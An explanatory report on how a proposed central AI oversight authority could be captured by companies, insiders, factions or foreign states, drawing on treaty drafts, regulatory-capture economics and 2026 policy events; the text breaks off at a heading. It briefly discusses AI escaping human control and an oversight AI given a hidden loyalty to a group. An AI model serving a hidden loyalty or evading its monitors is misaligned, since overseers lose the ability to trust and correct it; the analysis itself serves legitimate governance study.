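# Capture of a central AI oversight authority by insiders, factions or foreign states

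## What would a central AI authority control, and what counts as capturing it?

Developers create an advanced AI model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it took. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford the largest runs, and the chips come from a short supply chain. Governments can therefore count and inspect physical hardware, which they can't do for most software.

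Several proposals build on that fact to create a central AI authority, a national or international body with power to monitor, license or halt AI development across many developers. Supporters fear that unsupervised developers may build dangerous systems, especially ones that people can no longer control. But the powers needed to stop a dangerous project could also be used to stop a harmless competitor, and a list of every large computing site in the world could be used for purposes other than safety. Capture is the lasting diversion of a public body's powers from its stated purpose to the interests of a company, a group of insiders, a faction or a state. The damage it could do depends on what the body controls, which varies considerably between proposals.

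### Three designs

A licensing and monitoring agency leaves development to the labs. Developers report on their models to the agency, which tests the models and can penalise a developer or keep a model off the market. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, comes close to this design. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlies chatbots and coding assistants. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a software interface or its source code, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, companies do not need a licence from the Commission to start training a model.

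In a treaty coalition, states outlaw certain AI work at home and set up a technical body to check on one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a treaty article by article. Scher and colleagues, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would collect reports, approve chip transfers and monitor training runs day to day. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they offer many of their numbers as best guesses.

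In the third design, the law allows only one approved project to build the most capable AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international facility to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Training elsewhere above a compute cap (they suggest 10^24 FLOP) would be illegal, and cloud-computing companies would have to block it. The facility would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, have their lifestyles monitored, and face prison if they broke their secrecy agreements. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that restates the plan, also gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally, so one organisation would both build the technology and police its potential competitors.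 Hausenloy and colleagues discuss several limitations, including the weakness of compute as a proxy for capability and the tension between broad membership and secrecy, but they leave largely open who would command the facility and who could stop its commanders.

A national version is also conceivable. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It did not ask Congress to ban private developers, and without a ban the programme would be one more competitor, though a very well funded one.

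### The powers, and their worth to a captor

The MIRI draft is the most useful guide to what an authority might control because it specifies powers that other proposals leave vague. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. Developers may carry out training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under supervision. These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. The EU's law presumes systemic risk only from 10^25. An authority on MIRI's terms would therefore have a say over much ordinary commercial model-building as well as the few largest projects.

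Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a developer must report a training run to the technical body before it starts and open up all the training code and data. Because the data may include trade secrets, health records and classified material, access to it is supervised and logged, and inspectors may not take storage devices out of the building. Inspectors can still remember ideas from the code they read, so a company with a friend among them would learn what its rivals were about to try well before any release.

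The power to approve or block training runs is also worth capturing. Inspectors from the United States and from China must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for their decision and does not limit the grounds for refusal. Where a lead of a few months matters, delay alone is worth money, so a corrupt inspector could sell quick approval to one developer and hold up another. The technical body also keeps a whitelist of approved training techniques, and a captor could block a rival by leaving its method off the list, without mentioning the rival.

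Exempting a friend would be even easier. The technical body may grant carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the Director-General deems safe, subject to veto by the leading states. A carve-out can exempt a training run from the general ban, which would let its holder train at a scale the treaty denies to everyone else. A run labeled "safety evaluation" would look legitimate on paper.

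Article V governs chips. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, the Nvidia accelerator that Scher and colleagues use as a unit of measure, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. This threshold supports the limits on training, because 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and roughly two years to reach 10^24. States must submit a register of chip locations, quantities, serial numbers and network connections and update it at least every 90 days. Except in emergencies, nobody may move chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. The body can also require a state to gather its chips into fewer places, partly because this makes them easier to monitor and disable. It also makes them easier to disable for anyone else who holds the register, including a hostile air force.

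The technical body can order a pause in a run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring finds "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, and the pause lasts until the body deems it safe to continue. Articles IV and V contain no remote off-switch, but Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to distinguish training from the everyday use of finished models. If those mechanisms could also disable a chip, whoever controlled them could remotely shut down a company's or a country's AI services.

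The draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would endanger the treaty's verification methods. States would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes the task practical. With so few people to track, anyone who captured the authority would also inherit something close to a directory of the field, which they could use to recruit or intimidate researchers. Another problem is that the ban on work that endangers verification arguably covers showing that the monitoring system has a back door. Scher and colleagues accept that such powers invite authoritarian abuse, but judge the present course riskier.

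The designs differ sharply in only one power, the ability to copy weights. The MIRI draft requires developers to hand over checkpoints (saved copies of a model) whenever the technical body asks. Most of these models would be below the ban's threshold, so a thief would get something well behind today's best, whereas a thief inside MAGIC would have the only frontier models in the world.

Some further provisions would make a captor stronger than the list of powers suggests. Article II presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and the coalition may respond with sanctions and, ultimately, more forceful disruption. The states decide on such action, but some of their evidence comes from the technical body, so a false finding could lead to sanctions or force. The authority's reach would probably also grow. Scher and colleagues cite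 an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their research ban is meant to stop that decline, but if it fails, the authority must supervise ever smaller clusters. Hausenloy and colleagues likewise expect to lower their cap over time. An early captor would therefore gain wider jurisdiction for reasons that everyone accepts.

### Capture and its neighbours

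An authority can fail badly without being captured. Inspectors who miss an illegal cluster because the register is out of date are incompetent, and better staff or equipment would fix this. A larger budget does not help when inspectors have been captured and miss the clusters of one particular owner year after year.

Lawful policy change is harder to distinguish from capture. The MIRI draft provides for changing its thresholds and for ending its restrictions once the danger has passed. If the United States and China raised the ban's threshold to 10^25 because research on controlling AI had made real progress, the treaty would be working as its drafters intended, even if the decision later proved unwise. If they raised it because one company's next model needed a higher limit, and people about to take jobs at that company had prepared the evidence, that would look like capture, although the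 vote and the text might be identical. An outsider can seldom tell the two apart from a single decision. The definition therefore refers to a lasting diversion, because a run of decisions that all favour the same party, and that the stated purpose cannot explain, is stronger evidence of capture.

Whether an action counts as capture also depends heavily on the authority's stated purpose. A national AI project that strengthens the United States against China serves its purpose, but a president who turned it on the opposition party would have captured it. If an international authority favored the United States in the same way, that would count as capture by a member state. The design in the MIRI draft is a borderline case because only two states, the United States and China, hold seats on its governing council at the start. If those two steered the coalition to their common advantage, the other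 members might reasonably call it capture, even if the two states saw it only as leadership.

An AI system escaping human control, which many of these bodies would exist to prevent, is not capture, because no person or organisation has diverted the authority. The distinction is less clear if the authority relies on AI for its own monitoring and somebody has given that system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. This counts as capture because a person caused the AI's misconduct.

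### Who would do it, and what would follow

Regulated companies have the most ordinary motive, which is to get lenient rules for themselves and sometimes strict ones for newcomers. They also have expertise that the authority needs and jobs that its staff may want. Insiders, from a technician to the Director-General, already have the access that others must work to get. A government, or a faction such as a ruling party or a security agency, can appoint and dismiss the authority's officials and fund its work. A foreign state can recruit spies and break into networks, and if it is a member of the authority, it can also press its case through official channels. These captors may well work together, since a foreign intelligence service usually needs an insider.

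Capture can take four forms, depending on what the captor wants from the authority. A company under investigation gains most from a blinded authority, which misses what the company is doing because reports go unread or inspectors check the wrong places. A company with competitors gains from a biased authority, which has the information it needs but treats companies unequally. A faction may prefer to use the authority as a weapon, directing pause orders, research bans and interviews at its opponents. Others may rob the authority, passing code, chip locations or model weights to someone with no right to them. A single theft is espionage, but it becomes capture when the channel lasts. This may be the hardest form to notice, because a thief with a steady supply has good reason to let the authority keep making honest decisions.

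Outsiders can also stop an oversight body from examining AI models without capturing it. Until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The administration didn't need to corrupt the institute's staff, because the institute depended on access that another government could cut off. An international authority without legal rights of inspection would be in the same position.

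### Where things stand

No global authority with the powers described above exists, and the proposals now before governments are far more modest than MIRI's or MAGIC. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. Twenty-two leaders signed it at the launch. They represented twenty states and the European Commission, because two signed for Finland, though some press reports counted 22 states. The call urges companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

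Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers that model, inside the UN. He is keeping other forms open so that nobody rejects the idea merely for its UN label, as the Romanian site DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying Politico. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the statement as non-binding and says the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The MIRI treaty could not begin without the United States and China. If the institution had only the functions in the statement, its officials would have no licences to sell and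 no power to switch off chips. Companies or states could still withhold information from it or bias its findings, and if verification gave it access to models, someone could steal the models through it.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, CNA reported. The scientists want the registry to become public eventually. Until then, it would be a confidential record of how containment fails, which would make it attractive to spies. Six American firms had already signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement mechanism, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said days before the request that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI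 systems.

Two more declarations followed in November. President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and companies behind a Paris Call on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked means of enforcement. The French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published, state that no single actor, including an international organisation, can manage all the risks alone, which seems at odds with the plans for one central body.

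Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said power was moving from states to a few companies and people, and admitted that the UN is not adequately equipped for the shift, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so most of the one-year period will fall under his successor.

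## How do regulated companies gain control of their regulator?

No central AI authority exists yet, so the evidence on capture by industry comes from older regulators of railways, banks, patents, aircraft and oil rigs. Economists first explained capture as companies paying politicians for the rules they want. Later writers added that a company can buy an official's silence, and that officials may come to share an industry's outlook without any payment.

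### Buying the rules

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Most later work on regulatory capture starts from this article, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler's reasoning depends on how widely gains and losses are spread. A rule that raises prices may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars. The firms will pay for lobbying and campaign contributions, but it isn't worth a customer's time even to find out that the rule exists. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore makes ten well-funded enemies and wins few votes in return.

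Industries often want the state to keep out competitors more than they want its money. In Stigler's example, American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year. Cash payments of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start up since 1938.

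Rules that look technical can protect companies from competitors. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Concern for road surfaces can't explain that difference. A compute threshold for AI training could similarly favor one company if an authority set it slightly above what that company needed and below what its challenger needed.

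Stigler's statistical evidence was thin. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier than others, and tested this on eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". Sam Peltzman extended the theory in 1976 to allow for officials who balance several interests and do not always favour business. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman also points out that a rule can improve safety on balance and still favour large firms. The cost of proving that a medicine works is far easier for big drug companies to bear than for small ones, and many small American banks closed because of the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms. Mandatory AI testing may well have the same effect, so the decline of small developers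 under a new authority would be poor evidence that anyone had captured it.

### Paying for silence

In Stigler's account, the favours an industry seeks require a law or a ruling, which is public. An agency can also help a company less visibly, by not reporting what it knows. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), the working paper behind their 1991 article, models this with a legislature, an agency and a monopoly firm. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The legislature does not, and the agency finds out only some of the time. When the agency does find out, it has proof, which it can pass on or hide but cannot forge.

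As long as the legislature is unsure of a firm's costs, it has to offer terms that a high-cost firm could accept. A low-cost firm can then pose as a high-cost one, make less effort and keep the difference as profit. An honest report from the agency would eliminate this profit, so the firm would be willing to spend up to that amount to have the agency report that it found nothing.

Hidden payments are inefficient, however. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, and most officials would rather have cash than its equivalent in dinners. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the official a benefit worth one dollar. If the firm's stake is S, the official can gain at most S ÷ (1 + λ) by keeping quiet. The legislature can therefore rely on an honest report only if the official's extra reward for producing the evidence, R, is at least as large:

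R ≥ S ÷ (1 + λ)

With a stake of $10 million and a λ of 4, the reward must be at least $2 million. Stricter policing of bribery raises λ, which lowers the reward needed to keep officials honest.

In the model, the legislature can also reduce the stake by giving a firm that claims high costs weaker incentives to cut them. A low-cost firm that makes the same claim then earns less profit, but production becomes less efficient. The possibility of bribery therefore makes the regulation worse even though no bribe is paid, and an investigator who looked only for payments would miss this harm.

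The model also gives a reason to doubt that opposing lobbies keep an agency honest. Laffont and Tirole add a group of residents who suffer from the firm's pollution. When the legislature is uninformed, the firm keeps its hidden profit and produces less, which reduces pollution. Both groups therefore benefit from the agency's silence, and their pressures on it add up. Consumers who want the truth to come out have no influence in the model, because groups can only pay the agency to withhold information. In AI licensing, a developer might pay to hide evidence that its AI model is dangerous, and an established rival might pay to hide evidence that a newcomer's is safe.

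Laffont and Tirole assume a benevolent legislature, which they admit is an oversimplification. That assumption would be especially doubtful for an international AI authority, because its overseers would include governments with their own national champions.

### What a day's delay is worth

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that the annualised revenue of the AI developer Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018; figures from the 2024 revision) reports that American patent examiners, who decide on applications worth a great deal to companies, typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years. At the upper figure, an examiner would need about 1,700 years to earn the $178 million or so that Anthropic takes in each day at that rate.

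The comparison overstates what the developer stands to lose, because it counts revenue rather than profit and the developer would keep selling its existing models while it waited for a licence. Customers might also buy the new model later. But the comparison leaves out the customers a rival could win permanently during the delay, and the chance that investors would lower their valuation of the company by far more than the missing sales. It also ignores how hard the bargain would be to arrange, for example because the examiner might be honest or a colleague might notice.

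Laffont and Tirole's condition allows a fairer calculation, though the inputs here are invented. Suppose an examiner finds a fault that would delay a new model by 30 days, and the delay would cost the company only 5% of its revenue over that period, or about $267 million. If the company must spend ten dollars to deliver one dollar's worth of benefit to the examiner, the examiner's reward for reporting the fault would have to be nearly $27 million. If the company must spend a hundred dollars, the reward would still have to be $2.7 million.

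Public bodies do not pay their staff on that scale, so an AI authority would have to rely mostly on reducing what a company stands to lose from an honest report, or on making one examiner's silence worth less. If two teams tested each model independently and either could report a fault, the company would have to corrupt both. The company would also have less to lose if a finding led, where possible, to restrictions on the model's dangerous uses instead of a block on its release.

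### Capture without a bargain

Many officials who would refuse a bribe can still end up on the industry's side. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines why American financial regulators so often sided with banks in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. In one case, while a customer was suing Citibank over credit card late fees, the bank's main federal supervisor proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest, which freed Citibank from California's limits on them. The Supreme Court deferred to the supervisor, and Citibank won.

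Kwak thinks self-interest cannot fully explain such decisions, because many regulators seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the public. In work quoted by ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, he proposes that they believed this because regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they consider higher in status, and people in their social networks. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, used the term "cognitive capture" for supervisors' habit of solving problems together with a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules.

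Companies can also exploit what regulators don't know. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whose work Kwak discusses, describes how companies swamp American agencies with complex material that the agencies must consider by law. An agency may also be unable to check what a company tells it.

An AI authority would be exposed to all of this. Many of its examiners would have trained or worked with the people they examined, and they might sincerely regard one laboratory as the responsible one. If a respected former colleague told them that an alarming test result was an artefact of the test, they would be inclined to believe it, sometimes correctly.

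Cultural capture is very hard to demonstrate. Kwak concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), noting that nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. He also grants that reasonable people could disagree about many of the deregulatory decisions when regulators made them. The theory is plausible, but much of its support comes from cases that observers selected after a disaster.

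### The revolving door, measured

The best statistical evidence on industry influence concerns officials who leave for jobs with the firms that appear before them. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied 1,023,669 American patent applications that examiners decided between 2001 and 2016. Almost all of the firms that later hired examiners were law firms that file applications for clients, rather than the companies that owned the inventions. The patent office assigns applications to examiners within a technical field more or less at random, so an examiner is unlikely to have simply picked the easy cases from a favoured firm.

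Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points against an average grant rate of 63%. The lower estimates come from comparing an examiner's decisions on the future employer with the same examiner's decisions on other firms, so general leniency alone doesn't explain them. The patents also appear to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

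Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several tests to rule out the possibility that examiners favoured a firm because its applications were good, and wanted to work there for the same reason. They found that examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped for a job. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. These results make career ambition the most likely explanation, though Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that they do not imply explicit deals. A shared understanding, or reluctance to annoy a possible employer, would produce the same figures.

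This happened with a fairly modest pay gap. A departing examiner without a law degree could expect to earn $100,000 or more in most large cities, and one with a law degree could start at up to $160,000. Leading AI developers can offer much more than that to the people an AI authority would need.

Patterns differ at other agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite earlier studies that tended to find no capture among bank examiners, and another that found that law firms defending clients against the US Securities and Exchange Commission hired the agency's tougher prosecutors. An official who wants a private job may need to show skill, sometimes by being strict. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reviews the literature and likewise finds that the effects vary from agency to agency.

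It is unclear whether an AI authority should ban its staff from joining developers. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a company might prefer to reward lenient officials with jobs rather than bribes. Everyone at the agency can see where lenient colleagues ended up, so the company's promise to reward leniency is credible. But the paper finds that a blanket ban is usually less efficient than a rule under which permission to take the job depends on what the official reported. A ban could also put off the best candidates, as Tabakovic and Wollmann warn, and an AI authority would have few to choose from.

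### Allegation and proof

After a disaster, commentators tend to blame capture quickly, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that these commentators seldom prove it. One often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because such bodies come to take "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter records a prediction by an interested party, and it doesn't show what the commission did.

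They define regulatory capture as the repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- state what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

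Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they consider false accusations the more common error. They think Stigler's example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, comes closest to meeting the standard, though they have doubts about even that case. Their test is also narrower than the definition of capture this report uses for an AI authority, because it would not count an agency as captured if its staff had drifted towards the industry's outlook without any effort by the industry.

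The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes is a stronger case of regulatory capture than most. The agency has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf because it lacks the staff and expertise to check everything itself. Two of the new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a wrong reading.

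The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about this software from the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

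The public interest in safe aircraft is clear enough for Carpenter and Moss's test, and Boeing plainly acted to get its way. However, deceiving a regulator doesn't necessarily mean capturing it. The cases in which FAA managers overruled specialists are better evidence of capture, because the agency had the information and its managers still sided with the company. Congress had also encouraged delegation, so Boeing isn't solely to blame for the system. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it by requiring the FAA to approve individually the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. An AI authority might have to rely on developers' own safety tests in its early years, and it would then face the same difficulty.

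The evidence that oil companies controlled the US Minerals Management Service is weaker. The agency leased offshore oil tracts, collected the government's royalties and inspected rigs for safety. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill, a columnist quoted by Carpenter and Moss called the agency a rubber stamp for BP. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. These findings concerned companies other than BP and did not explain the accident.

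In another chapter of the same volume, Christopher Carrigan disputes that the agency was captured. He argues that politicians and the public wanted offshore oil and its revenue, and that the agency did what they asked. If he is right, the agency's priorities were at least partly lawful policy, even if unwise.

The Interior Department then divided the agency into separate bureaus for leasing, safety and revenue, a separation that AI authorities could copy. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Even when safety inspectors no longer answer to the people collecting royalties, they may lack the skill to challenge an oil company's engineers.

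Carpenter and Moss believe that governments can prevent or limit capture. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new regulator, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without cancelling them. The case studies in their volume cover mostly American agencies, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, and found that various checks had kept industry's influence well short of complete. This is good evidence against Stigler's view that industry nearly always wins. It is less helpful for designing a new body, because agencies that resisted capture usually had several protections at once, and it is hard to tell which of them were effective.

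### What an AI licensing body would have in common

An authority that licensed frontier AI would regulate very few companies. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can invest more in political campaigns, since each firm keeps a large share of the gains and has less reason to leave the work to others. An examiner would also know which companies might later offer them a job. But the companies compete fiercely, and each would watch for favours to the others. That rivalry protects against decisions that favour one leading developer over another, but does little where the leaders agree, for example on weak liability rules or a licence fee that small competitors can't afford.

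Large business customers could offer some opposition to rules that raise prices. Stigler argued that an organised group of losers can delay or defeat an industry's demands, and noted that states with more livestock per rural resident licensed veterinarians later. Banks and software firms that buy AI services are at least as capable of organising as farmers. The people a dangerous model would harm are much more scattered, and many of them may not know they are at risk. Stigler's reasoning therefore gives more cause to fear lax safety rules than excessive ones, at least after the leading companies are secure.

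The shortage of expertise would make all the other problems worse. The authority would need recent experience from the laboratories to understand their work, and could not easily replace an examiner it suspected of bias. Carpenter and Moss's test depends on agreement about what the public interest requires, which would also be scarce. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found 14 different goals for AI regulation in 17 interviews with experts.

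Finally, such a body would make few decisions, so favouritism would be hard to detect statistically. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect it because they had data on over a million decisions. To have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in approval rates from a baseline of 63%, a statistician would need roughly 340 decisions on favoured companies and 340 on others. An authority that licensed 30 models a year would take more than two decades to make that many.

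## How far has the AI industry already shaped the bodies that oversee it?

AI regulators have made too few decisions for anyone to study them the way Tabakovic and Wollmann studied patent examiners. Researchers have instead interviewed people who work on AI policy and searched the news for signs of industry influence. They found plenty of influence, though capture is much harder to establish.

### What policy experts saw

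Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which companies can influence policy, asked whether any were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

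| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that rules would cost the United States its race with China; publishing voluntary safety policies that could become the model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings, some of them through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research centres and professorships; supplying computing power that universities lack |
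| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data while publicising responsible uses |
| Status | 7 | Relying on officials' respect for well-known executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles; hosting events jointly with news outlets |

Only four experts named donations and gifts as important, although Stigler's theory starts from payments to politicians. The experts worried more about who gets to define the problem. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more of them.

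They disagreed on whether the revolving door already mattered. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who took a stake in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

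Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, whereas the classic theory predicts strict rules that keep out newcomers. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and duties that fall on the businesses using a general-purpose model instead of on its developer. Some also expected poor enforcement. One pointed to Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing adverts by race. This expert said technology companies had been able to break old rules for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening.

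No expert thought companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory institutions, the kind of influence that would matter most to a new central authority. This is only slightly reassuring, because hardly any such institutions existed in early 2024.

The table shows how many experts thought each channel important, but a channel can seem important without changing any policy. The sample wasn't random, and the interviewer's list may have prompted some of the answers. Lobbying records do support the experts' sense of scale. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. But most of the experts did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had.

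### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery and lobbying to hyping a technology and complaining about unfair rules, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection their own group had built, and 75 were Reuters reports from the months around four events: the British AI summit of 2023, the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, the Seoul summit of 2024 and the Paris summit of 2025. They counted 249 instances and found at least one in 89 of the 100 articles.

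The count is a reasonable guide to what journalists report about the industry. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common conduct was breaking existing laws or interpreting them in self-serving ways, especially on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. About half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles).

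However, the results depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the group collected itself but only 3% of the Reuters sample, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Both sets of figures could mislead, because much lobbying happens in private, where Reuters would miss it, and researchers who study capture are likely to save articles about it.

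The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two members of the team read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. Another team might well have ended up with different labels.

A larger problem is that most of the 27 mechanisms are things a company does, whether or not a regulator gives way. A company that ignores copyright law may have no hold over a regulator. The list also includes governments that adopt the industry's framing, but a minister may have come to believe in competitiveness without a lobbyist's help. Neither example would be enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither the extent of capture nor its causes, yet they conclude that policymakers should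 treat it as an emergency. Their count can't support that conclusion. They also didn't code articles about any other industry, so it is impossible to say whether 249 is high.

### From 90 days to 30

Changes between drafts of a single rule can be better evidence of the industry's influence than a count of news reports, because they show what the industry gained. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that expanded federal oversight of advanced AI. The order requests about a month of access to developers' models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

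PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) relays a consultant's account that Trump had been due to sign a stricter draft of the order in late May, but delayed after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had previously advised the White House on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

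If the consultant is right, this case meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. Policy moved towards what the industry wanted, and it moved because the industry objected. It is less clear that the public lost out. A 90-day review would give testers more time to find dangerous flaws, but it would also delay useful models, and nobody has shown which period is better. The order also gave the government more access to new models than it would otherwise have had. At worst, this was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

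### Auditors whom the companies choose

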